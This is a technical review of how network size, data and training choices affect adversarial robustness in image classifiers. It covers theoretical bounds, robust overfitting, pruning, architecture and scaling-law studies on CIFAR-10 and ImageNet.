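A large Lipschitz constant doesn't make a network vulnerable, though. L depends on the function's steepest slope, which may lie in the empty space between classes. If two balls of opposite classes are 0.01 apart, a function that equals −1 on one and +1 on the other has an L of at least 200, yet classifies both balls correctly. The law therefore proves that a small network that fits noisy labels must be steep somewhere, but it doesn't prove that the network must have adversarial examples.

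### Weakening the assumptions

The law requires label noise because, without it, the family might contain a smooth function that fits every label perfectly, and no lower bound on L would follow. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. But Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law no longer applies if training stops before the network fits those errors.

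The limit on the size of the weights matters too. Bubeck and Sellke describe a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter, which can be as large as 2^(2^d). Its value selects one function from a very long list, at least one of which matches at least three quarters of the random labels. L stays below a limit that does not depend on n. As with the 245-bit weights, the number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity when each one can store unlimited information.

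Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and assume only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. Their bound is

L ≥ τ · √(n/p)

again up to constants and logarithms. The factor d disappears because a function with a small L can vary much more over arbitrary bounded data than over isoperimetric data. To keep L constant, this bound requires only about n parameters, which is 784 times fewer than nd for MNIST and 3,072 times fewer for CIFAR-10. It also holds for other norms, including ℓ∞.

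Wu and colleagues' bound is weaker because it assumes less about the data, and it does not show that fewer parameters suffice. They suggest that about n parameters may be enough in practice, and note that a network with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. That is 20 times n, which is consistent with their bound, but it would also be consistent with the original law if CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of about 20.

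The table compares the orders of magnitude for the two datasets, without constants or logarithms:

| Result | Parameters | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fitting, necessary and sufficient | √n | 245 | 224 |
| Constant L without isoperimetry, necessary | n | 60,000 | 50,000 |
| Robust fitting at ρ near 1, fully connected, necessary | d² | 615,000 | 9.4 million |
| Constant L with isoperimetry, necessary | nd | 47 million | 154 million |
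| Robust fitting at ρ near 1, sufficient | nd² | 37 billion | 472 billion |

All five results concern either whether a design can fit every dataset or whether a function can fit noise and remain smooth everywhere. None gives the number of parameters a network needs to classify real digits robustly, and that number could be smaller than any of the larger figures.

Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on what size can achieve. Any function that fits noisy labels to within σ² − τ, however many parameters it has, must satisfy

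L ≥ τ · n^(1/d)

up to constants. As n grows, the points crowd together in the bounded region, and noise gives some close neighbours different labels. A function that fits both has to be steep between them. The effect is tiny unless n is exponentially large in d. For 60,000 points, n^(1/d) is 1.01 in 784 dimensions and about 2 in 15. Wu and colleagues conclude that more data can hurt robust fitting, and suggest using fewer training points or padding the inputs with extra dimensions. That advice only makes sense for a trainer who insists on fitting the noise.

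No amount of width can lower L below the limit, which is a reason not to rely on size. This doesn't prove that a wider network is less robust than a narrower one.

Wu and colleagues also have a result in the opposite direction, for new data. For any learning method that only produces functions with a given L, they construct a distribution on which the method needs exponentially many examples in d to come close to the lowest possible error. So on some distributions, learning a smooth function that generalises takes an enormous amount of data, however many parameters the function has.

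### Adversarial training in very wide networks

Even if a network is large enough to fit the data robustly, training still has to find the right weights. Gao and colleagues proved that it can do so in very wide networks, at least for the attack used in training. Their trainer runs gradient descent on attacked images and keeps the weights within a set distance of their random starting values. For a ReLU network with H hidden layers, a width of order

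R⁹H¹⁶/η⁷ (and at least d²)

guarantees with high probability that at some point in training

loss under the training attack ≤ lowest worst-case loss within that distance + η

R sets how far the weights may move. Halving η multiplies the first expression by 128, and doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 65,536, so extra depth makes the conditions for this guarantee harder to meet. Gao and colleagues regard that as a limitation of their analysis.

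The proof avoids the problem with Danskin's theorem, where a step that lowers the loss on one worst-case image may raise it on another. In a very wide network, the output is almost linear in the weights near their starting values, so the loss at any fixed input is almost convex. Gao and colleagues can therefore treat the attacker as an opponent who picks a new loss at every step, and use a standard online-learning argument to show that the trainer does well on average.

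The guarantee holds for any attack used in training, even a weak one, but covers only that attack. For a network trained with FGSM, it means a low loss under FGSM, which Madry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks reached without any robustness to PGD. Training with PGD likewise gives a guarantee only against PGD, so the theorem does not establish that a PGD-trained network resists all first-order attacks.

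The proof by Gao and colleagues also requires that weights with a low worst-case loss exist near the starting point. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove that such weights exist by assuming that a related family of smooth functions contains a robust classifier. When they replace this assumption with an explicit calculation for squared ReLU units, the required width grows as 1/η^(d+1). With d = 784 pixels and η = 0.1, that factor alone is 10^785. They accept that such results offer only qualitative guidance. These results all concern the training set, and they note that robustness on new data seems harder to achieve and depends much less on capacity.

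### Robustness on new data

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between their law and robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, approach it through the gap between training loss and test loss under attack, using squared error. Suppose that a function has Lipschitz constant L and a training error of σ² − τ. A change of size ε moves its output by at most Lε, so its loss on attacked training points is at most (√(σ² − τ) + Lε)². On new data, the expected loss is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise. The gap is therefore at least

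σ² − (√(σ² − τ) + Lε)²

With σ² = 0.04, a perfect fit and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.03 for L = 1. The lower bound falls to zero at L = 2 and is uninformative for steeper functions. The test side of this calculation involves no attack, so the gap comes from ordinary overfitting to noise.

More and colleagues use the gap to recover the n^(1/d) bound on L. For functions with a low expected loss under attack, they get a bound that also depends on ε and levels off at order 1/ε as n grows. Wu and colleagues' bound still applies to these functions, so the levelling off does not mean that a smoother fit is possible. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, p. More and colleagues explain that p would enter only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry, so their link between the law and generalisation cannot be used to predict whether a larger network will be more robust on new images.

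### A square-root rule for in-context learning

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, derive a link between size and robustness for in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Their attacker shifts the distribution of tasks instead of altering a single input. The size of the shift, r, measures how far the tasks have to move on average. For linear regression tasks and a network with one layer of simplified attention, the error under the worst shift is at most

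error without a shift + C₁ r √(d/m) + C₂ r²/√N + smaller terms

where m is the dimension of each attention head, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The shift that a network can tolerate therefore grows at least as √m, so a head four times as large tolerates twice the shift. This is a guarantee for large networks, whereas the law of robustness is a requirement that small ones fail to meet.

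The role of m depends on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the network's sensitivity to the task shrinks as √(d/m). But the formula their ideal network computes, a regularised linear regression on the examples in the prompt, does not contain m.

In simulations, the tolerated shift grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters by flipping the labels of some examples in the prompt. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share was 44%, 51% and 59% for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. But with four examples, the 3-billion model tolerated slightly more than the 7-billion one (60% against 57%), and a Cerebras model with 1.3 billion parameters tolerated less than one with 590 million (20% against 30%).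 A model that stays accurate when most of the labels are wrong cannot be relying mainly on those labels, so a high score may partly reflect how little it learns from the prompt.

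## Fitting and generalising in larger adversarially trained networks

Most theoretical estimates of how many parameters a network needs concern fitting the training data. Larger PGD-trained networks usually do better on new images too, but early stopping or more training data often helps more.

### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNets with 152 to 638 layers on ImageNet, using PGD at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale. Their attack picks one of the thousand classes at random and moves the image towards it, with 30 steps in training and 2,000 in testing:

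| Layers | 152 | 200 | 338 | 518 | 638 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 62.1% | 63.5% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy, targeted PGD | 42.2% | 43.8% | 44.6% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. In clean training, the same change raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.5 points, and the gains became marginal beyond 200 layers. Xie and Yuille infer that the 152-layer network underfits. They think adversarial images have a more complex distribution than clean ones, so a network deep enough for clean images is still too shallow for adversarial ones.

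The results are consistent with underfitting, because a network that underfits should improve on new images as it grows, but test accuracy does not directly measure how well a network fits its training data. The deeper networks were also more accurate on unaltered images, with a gain of 3.3 points from 152 to 338 layers. The 152-layer network kept 68% of its accuracy under attack and the 638-layer network kept 69%, so the deeper networks did better under attack mainly because they recognised more images to begin with. The attack is also fairly mild for its size, because it targets a randomly chosen class that usually looks nothing like the correct one. This means the robust accuracies in the table are not comparable with results from untargeted attacks.

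Some details of training mattered as much as depth. Batch normalisation uses statistics from the current batch during training and stored averages during testing. When Xie and Yuille switched to the stored averages for the last ten passes through the training data, the 152-layer network's robust accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.2%, a bigger gain than they got from more than doubling the depth.

### Correct predictions and stable ones

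Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, split robustness into two parts. An image is robust if the network classifies it correctly and no allowed change alters the prediction. They use "perturbation stability" for the share of images that meet the second condition, whether the prediction is right or wrong. If a network classifies eight of ten images correctly and seven predictions are stable, including one wrong one, then six images are robust.

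Their training loss has a separate term for each part:

loss at x + λ · (highest loss in the allowed set − loss at x)

With λ = 1, the loss at x cancels and the formula is that of ordinary PGD training. A larger λ gives more weight to stability. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer ResNets of three widths on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255:

| λ | Width factor | Correct without an attack | Stable | Robust |
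|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 77.30% | 66.48% | 47.99% |
| 1 | 5 | 85.82% | 62.23% | 50.87% |
| 1 | 10 | 85.62% | 61.62% | 50.12% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.67% | 72.73% | 47.44% |
| 2 | 5 | 83.49% | 67.53% | 54.10% |
| 2 | 10 | 85.41% | 65.71% | 55.78% |

At λ = 1, the widest network was 8.3 points more accurate on unaltered images than the narrowest and 4.9 points less stable. The net gain in robust accuracy was 2.1 points, the same as Madry and colleagues found for their tenfold widening in 2017. Increasing the width factor from 5 to 10 slightly reduced robust accuracy.

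Some of the lost stability is harmless, because stable predictions can be wrong. A network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. The narrow network made stable but wrong predictions on 18.5% of all images, compared with 11.5% for the widest network. But the widest network was also slightly less stable on images it classified correctly. Under attack, 59% of those images were still classified correctly, compared with 62% for the narrow network.

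Wu and colleagues trace this to the local Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope of the loss within the allowed set around an image. For very wide, fully connected networks whose weights stay near their random starting values, they prove that the length of the loss gradient is at most of order √(mH), where m is the width and H the number of layers. Quadrupling the width doubles this bound. The bound alone doesn't prove that gradients grow with width, but when they recorded the largest gradient along each attack during training on CIFAR-10, it was generally larger in wider networks.

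The finding by Wu and colleagues need not contradict the law of robustness, in which more parameters allow a smoother function. The law concerns the smoothest function a network could represent while fitting noisy data, whereas Wu and colleagues measured the functions that training produced. A wide network may be able to represent a smoother function that training does not produce because the objective puts too little weight on smoothness.

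Their remedy is to strengthen that incentive by raising λ in wider networks. With the best λ tested for each width, the widest network's lead over the narrowest grew from 2.1 points to 6.5. For TRADES, which has a similar penalty, the best values were 9, 12 and 18 for the three widths. The original TRADES paper had used 6 for its wide network, after tuning on a smaller one, and this choice lowered the widest network's score by 2.25 points.

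Tuning λ on a wide network takes a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues also automated it. They tune λ on a narrow network and record the ratio between the ordinary loss and the extra loss under attack. While the wide network trains, their method raises λ whenever this ratio falls below the recorded value. The method reached 56.46% robust accuracy in 50 hours of computation, while manual tuning reached 56.43% in 192 hours. Under AutoAttack, the wide network had 54.73% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network, so most of the improvement also holds against stronger attacks.

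Differences in training time can distort comparisons between widths. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) stopped training each of its fully connected networks once it reached 99% accuracy on the training data, which took up to seven passes for narrow networks but only two for the widest. In some of the deeper networks, stability at first fell as width increased. When all the networks trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. That experiment used ordinary cross-entropy training, so it doesn't contradict the results for PGD-trained networks, but the number of passes matters even more in adversarial training.

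### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, accuracy on new images usually keeps improving, or at least doesn't fall, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training behaves differently. After a certain point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

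| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Robust accuracy, best point | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then declined. Over the same period, accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the decline. Wu and colleagues attribute most of this late decline to a loss of stability.

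In robust overfitting, the network resists the training attack on training images but fails against the same attack on new ones. Catastrophic overfitting is a separate problem in which robustness suddenly collapses during one-step training. Testing the network with PGD on the training data reveals this collapse.

Larger perturbation limits make robust overfitting worse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the overfitting is much less pronounced at 2 than at the larger limits.

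Stopping early avoids most of the damage. A ResNet-18 kept 53.1% robust accuracy when 1,000 training images were set aside to choose the stopping point, almost the same as the 53.3% at its best point on the test set. Rice, Wong and Kolter also found that PGD training, if stopped at its best point, matched nearly all the newer methods of the time. It reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. Comparing one method at its best point with another at the end of training can easily make the effect of early stopping look like the effect of a better method or a larger network.

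To study size separately, Rice, Wong and Kolter trained 28-layer ResNets of many widths. At every width, the error under attack was much higher at the end of training than at its lowest point. For fully trained networks, this error first rose with width and then fell, a pattern called double descent. The lowest error reached during training kept falling as the networks got wider. Greater width let the networks fit their training data more closely and generally made them more robust on new images, whereas longer training also improved the fit but made them less robust.

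The choice of training checkpoint can matter more than the size of the network. In a replication of Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, using the best checkpoint instead of the last raised robust accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, about four times the gain from making the network ten times wider in the 2017 original.

In theory, networks that fit their adversarial training data almost perfectly can generalise well or poorly. Gao and colleagues proved only that very wide networks reach a low training loss at some point during training. According to *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026), Fu and Wang showed in 2025 that prolonged adversarial training makes such networks less robust. However, *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that infinitely many weight settings can bring the adversarial training error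 close to zero and still perform well on new data under attack. The proof assumes good-quality data, well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation limit. It constructs these networks directly, so training may not find them. Shi, Liu and Cao also conclude that some gap between training and test performance under attack is unavoidable.

Larger networks do not necessarily widen this gap. *Concave Certificates* (2026) trained convolutional networks adversarially on only 1,000 MNIST images and found that making them wider or deeper did not greatly increase the gap, although many theoretical upper bounds on it grow steeply with network size.

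### When the training data are the limit

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a simple problem in which no amount of capacity can make up for missing data. The data are points in d dimensions from two classes, one centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ. The coordinates of θ have a typical size of 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4) is added to every coordinate of every point.

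A single labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. The learner uses the example as the weights w of a linear classifier, flipping the sign if the example comes from the second class. Each weight is mostly noise, but on a new point the noise largely cancels across the d coordinates, while the signal adds up to about d. With a suitable constant in σ, the error is at most 1%.

An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which is roughly εσd because noise dominates the weights, and exceeds the signal once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about σ² examples, which is of order √d. For the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, but the theorem only gives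 the rate at which the required number of images grows with d.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d training examples, every classifier has an expected error close to 50% under attack. The best possible estimate of θ from so few examples has no coordinate larger than ε, so the attacker can subtract it from points in the first class and add it to points in the second. The training examples then provide no way to tell the two classes apart. This result holds for any classifier size or training method, so a larger network would not help.

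The result depends on the data, however. In their second problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1, like the black and white pixels of MNIST. Linear classifiers again need about √d examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one, for any ε below 1. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed thresholds, and the network needed far fewer training images to become robust. The original network could have learned these thresholds, so the change only reduced its capacity. On CIFAR-10, thresholds made no significant difference.

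Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that data are a limit there too. A wide ResNet fitted the attacked training images completely but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. More capacity could not have lowered its training error, though it might have led training to a different solution. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. They used the best network size and training limit for each amount of data, so a poor choice of size doesn't explain the difference.

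Extra training images improve robust accuracy even without human labels. Rice, Wong and Kolter used an ordinary classifier to predict labels for 500,000 additional images and added these to CIFAR-10. The best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. This is three points higher than the best result of a much larger network, a 28-layer ResNet with a width factor of 10, trained without the extra images.

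Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain why labels matter so little here. They split the error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as Wu and colleagues did a year later. Only the accuracy part needs correct labels, because measuring stability only requires comparing the network's predictions before and after an attack.

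The gains from extra data and larger networks can also add up. Wu and colleagues used their automatic λ and extra unlabelled images to train a 28-layer ResNet, which kept 60.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, over five points more than their deeper 34-layer network trained without the extra images. Doubling the width of the 28-layer network raised this to 61.84%.

More data doesn't improve a robust classifier on every measure. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies the same two kinds of problem as Schmidt and colleagues, and proves that extra data can widen the gap in error between robust and ordinary models before narrowing it. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) also finds cases where extra data makes a robust model less accurate. But both papers measure performance on unaltered data, so they don't contradict the finding that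 robust accuracy requires more examples.

### Small networks that training fails to make robust

When Madry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks gave every image the same label, either no robust weights existed or training had missed them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, found good evidence for the second explanation in a small MNIST network of their own:

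| How they obtained the small network | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 98.25% | 0% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Pruning a network four times as wide during adversarial training | 96.22% | 89.41% |

Exactly 11.35% of MNIST's test images are ones, so the second network evidently labelled every image a one. The third network is the same size but is robust to the attack on most images. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of training from scratch to a lack of capacity, but their pruned network suggests that a network of this size had enough capacity and that training had to start from a larger one.

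Their method alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary adversarial training with an added penalty that pulls the weights towards those of a smaller network. The second chooses that smaller network by keeping the filters with the largest weights in each layer and setting the rest to zero. The large network can thus come to rely on the filters that will remain. Training the small network alone did not work, even when it started with weights from the large one.

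Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, give two reasons why training might miss robust weights. One is that the worst-case image can jump when the weights barely move, as in the earlier example where the highest loss is |θ| and its slope flips from −1 to 1 at zero. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two settings of the weights and φ is the worst-case loss, they show that

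‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

where A and B measure how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the weights and the image change. The first term vanishes when the two settings are close together, but the second doesn't, and it grows with ε. The gradient at one setting can therefore be a poor guide to the next, even after a tiny step.

The other reason applies especially to narrow networks. A ReLU unit is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Dead units resist every attack, so adversarial training favours them. If a whole layer dies, the network gives a constant answer, and no gradient reaches the layers before it. If each unit had a 50% chance of dying, independently of the others, a layer of two filters, like the first layer of Madry and colleagues' smallest network, would die in a quarter of runs, but a layer of 32 would die in about one run in four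 billion. Real units don't die independently, but the example shows why wide layers are much less likely to die.

Liu and colleagues start training at ε = 0 and gradually increase ε to its final value. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, this raised an ordinary-sized network's accuracy under Square Attack from 80.4% to about 83%. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gained about 1.6 points under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. They argue that small networks need this warm-up too, because many of them have robust weights that training at a constant ε fails to find.

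Small networks are still at a disadvantage on harder data. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) reports that robustness in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 fell as pruning removed more of the network, though a large network pruned to a smaller size still beat an unpruned network of about that size. Newer methods choose more carefully what to remove. HYDRA, as *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) explains, learns an importance score for every weight during adversarial training, removes the least important weights and then trains the rest further on adversarial examples. Its successor HARP also learns how much to remove from each layer. Another approach is distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large robust one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents it as a response to the fact that, in adversarial training,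 a network's size and design affect robust accuracy much more than ordinary accuracy.

Some pruned networks appear more robust than the originals. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which networks with about 96% of their weights removed could outperform the full network under attack. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 80% of their weights removed withstood FGSM and PGD better than full ones at nearly every perturbation limit. But its full networks were trained on clean data, and its PGD attack used at most ten steps. Lee and Chandrakasan found that comparisons between clean-trained networks can change by many points under a stronger attack, so this result is weak evidence about adversarial training.

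### Where to put the parameters

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to robustness because their position in the network matters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the depth of a 34-layer wide ResNet, whose layers are normally grouped into three successive stages of five blocks each. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and trained all 125 combinations with PGD on CIFAR-10.

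The most robust network had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the last. It had half as many parameters as the standard design, which ranked 45th. Robust accuracy differed by about six points among networks with about 20 million parameters, and some of these were more robust than networks with over 80 million. In such a large search, the top result is probably partly luck, but the five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage.

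Changing one stage at a time gave the same pattern. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages reduced robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage increased it. Narrowing the last stage also helped, up to a point. A network with width factors of 10, 10 and 4 reached about 54% robust accuracy with 17 million parameters, roughly matching the best network from the depth search, which had 22 million.

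Huang and colleagues explain this with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows with width and, much faster, with depth. The bound assumes random Gaussian weights, and it would imply that adding layers in the early stages hurts too, but those layers helped. Huang and colleagues suggest they helped because the network needs the capacity to learn the adversarial examples.

Although larger networks usually perform better, a smaller network with a different design can also outperform a larger one. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 has fewer parameters than their VGG network, but with the same constant ε its accuracy was 43.4% under Auto-PGD with the logit-ratio loss, compared with 41.4% for VGG. It was also almost ten percentage points more accurate on unaltered images.

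## Scaling laws and the present limits of size

Comparing two or three networks can show that larger ones are more robust, but not how soon further increases in size stop helping. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured this on CIFAR-10 with hundreds of training runs. Larger networks, more training images and better images all helped, but their results suggest that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited improvements in all three.

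### A formula for the loss under attack

Bartoldson and colleagues trained wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million images from generative models. With rare exceptions, a network saw each image only once. They used the TRADES loss and ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated images have the same statistics as real ones. The FID ranged from 1.65 for their best generator to 35.54 for their worst.

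They then attacked the test images with 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss, which tends to leave accuracy about a point higher than AutoAttack does. To the resulting losses they fitted

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss on the test set, which combines performance with and without an attack. The first term is the cost of having a finite network, the second is the cost of having finite data, and E′ is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. The fit gave A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The other two constants depend on the quality of the images:

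B′ = 9.89 (1 + FID)^(−0.28)

E′ = 0.48 (1 + FID)^0.16

Because the exponents are so small, ten times as many parameters reduce the first term by only 42%, and ten times as many images reduce the second by only 41%.

Robust accuracy falls linearly with the loss L and is about 1.2575 − 0.75L. With perfect images and unlimited model size and data, L is 0.48 and robust accuracy is 90%. With images from the best generator, the limit is 84%.

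The formula also shows how much of the remaining error comes from each source. The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images. For a network of this size, with that many images at an FID of 1.65, the terms are:

| Source of error | Share of the loss | Robust accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Finite network | 0.059 | 4.4 points |
| Finite data | 0.075 | 5.6 points |
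| Imperfect images | 0.081 | 6.1 points |
| Remainder at any scale | 0.48 | 10.2 points |

The predicted accuracy is therefore 73.7%, and the network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. The match is partly luck, because the network was trained on some images more than once and the formula predicts accuracy under a slightly weaker attack. With the same data, making the network ten times larger would gain 1.9 points, and enlarging it without limit would gain only 4.4.

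The ceiling is an extrapolation, about 16 points above the accuracy of the best network trained for the study. A second formula, in which poor images limit the benefit of extra data sooner, gives a lowest possible loss of 0.52, or an accuracy of about 87%. Bartoldson and colleagues also left out runs in which networks with fewer than 100 million parameters saw more than 10 million high-quality images. Small networks underfitted in these runs and had higher losses than the formula predicts, so the formula probably understates the loss of very small networks. The constants also come from one network design, one dataset and one training method.

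### Dividing computation between size and data

Training a network of size N on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D operations. For a fixed budget, the formula gives the lowest loss when N grows as the budget to the power 0.48 and D as the budget to the power 0.52. With ten times the computation, the network should therefore be about three times as large and be trained on about three times as many images. Poor images shift the balance towards size. With images from their worst generator, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data directly from the training curves.

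The previous record network on CIFAR-10 had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and by this calculation it was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a 79-million-parameter network on 3.4 times as many images, and it reached 71.59%.

In the formula, such a gain arises because the second term falls by more than the first rises. If the larger network sees 100 million images, moving to the smaller one raises the first term from 0.064 to 0.085 and lowers the second from 0.109 to 0.082. The net reduction of 0.005 corresponds to about 0.4 points, somewhat less than the measured gain. The two changes nearly cancel, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. A network half the best size, trained for longer, reaches the same loss with only about 10% more computation.

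Scaling everything up together also becomes impractical long before the ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human accuracy on the attacked images, which would take 25,000 leading graphics processors about 3,000 years. Their largest network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

To learn why the loss had such a high floor, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, classified the attacked versions. The three people then classified the originals. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, so these small changes caused errors in people as well as in the network.

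On average, the three people recognised about 64% of the attacked images. Assuming they would also have recognised the other 7,371 images, which the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4's would be 85.31% by the same calculation.

This is the basis for the estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. A stricter count gives 7.3%, or 727 images. It treats an image as invalid if at most one of the four viewers chose the original label and no human chose it with high confidence. In 39% of these images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. In the others, the viewers could not make out any class clearly.

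Extra capacity cannot fix a wrong label. If an allowed change makes a horse look like a different animal, a network of any size that correctly classifies the changed picture will be marked wrong, because the label is still "horse". A function that always returns the original label may exist, since the boxes of allowed changes around images from different classes need not overlap. However, it would have to rely on traces of the original that people can't use. A very large network might learn such traces for its training images, but that gives no reason to expect it to recognise them in new ones.

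However, invalid images explain only part of the gap. The other 1,902 failures, or 72% of the total, were on images that still matched their labels. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, while estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. The remaining 17-point gap is a real shortcoming of the network, and the invalid images do not show whether size, data or a better training method would reduce it.

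The human study is also small, and its participants all knew the dataset. The attack targeted the network, so the 90.46% figure measures how often people recognised images made to fool a network, not how well they would resist attacks aimed at them. The predicted ceiling for networks comes from a fitted curve, while the human figure comes from errors on one network's adversarial examples, so their agreement near 90% is suggestive but could be a coincidence.

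### The best networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In April 2026, the same 366-million-parameter network still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, with 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Madry and colleagues' network ranked 79th, with 44.04%.

A modified copy of the leading network ranks second on RobustBench despite having a higher AutoAttack score, at 75.28%. The modification, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the trained network that makes its internal features sparser around their means. Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient for this operation lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, so the modification gave no gain in known robustness. AutoAttack also overstated the robust accuracy of another network with the same modification by 3.1 points. In both of these recent cases, a standard gradient test overstated robustness because it used the wrong gradient. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by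 their best known robust accuracy and treats AutoAttack and attacks designed for a particular defence as complementary.

Two papers from 2021 on the leaderboard, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, each trained several sizes of network with the same number of generated images:

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | Wide ResNet, 70 layers |
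|---|---|---|---|
| With 1 million generated images | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| With 100 million generated images | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |

In both papers, the largest network's accuracy under attack was about 7.6 points higher than the smallest's. In the second, accuracy without an attack rose by only 1.4 points, from 87.35% to 88.74%. The larger networks were therefore much better at resisting attacks on images they recognised, which was not true of Madry and colleagues' wide network in 2017. This is some of the clearest evidence that size helps robustness on new images when training data are plentiful. The benefit of size has a limit, however, since a network with 106 layers in the first paper reached 64.58%, only 0.38 points more than the one with 70.

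*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports the ImageNet record, 71.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ AutoAttack, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. The network also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained ones by about 14 points against ℓ2 attacks and 13 against ℓ1 attacks, neither of which it had trained on. Because parameters and images grew together, the result can't show how much of the gain came from model size.

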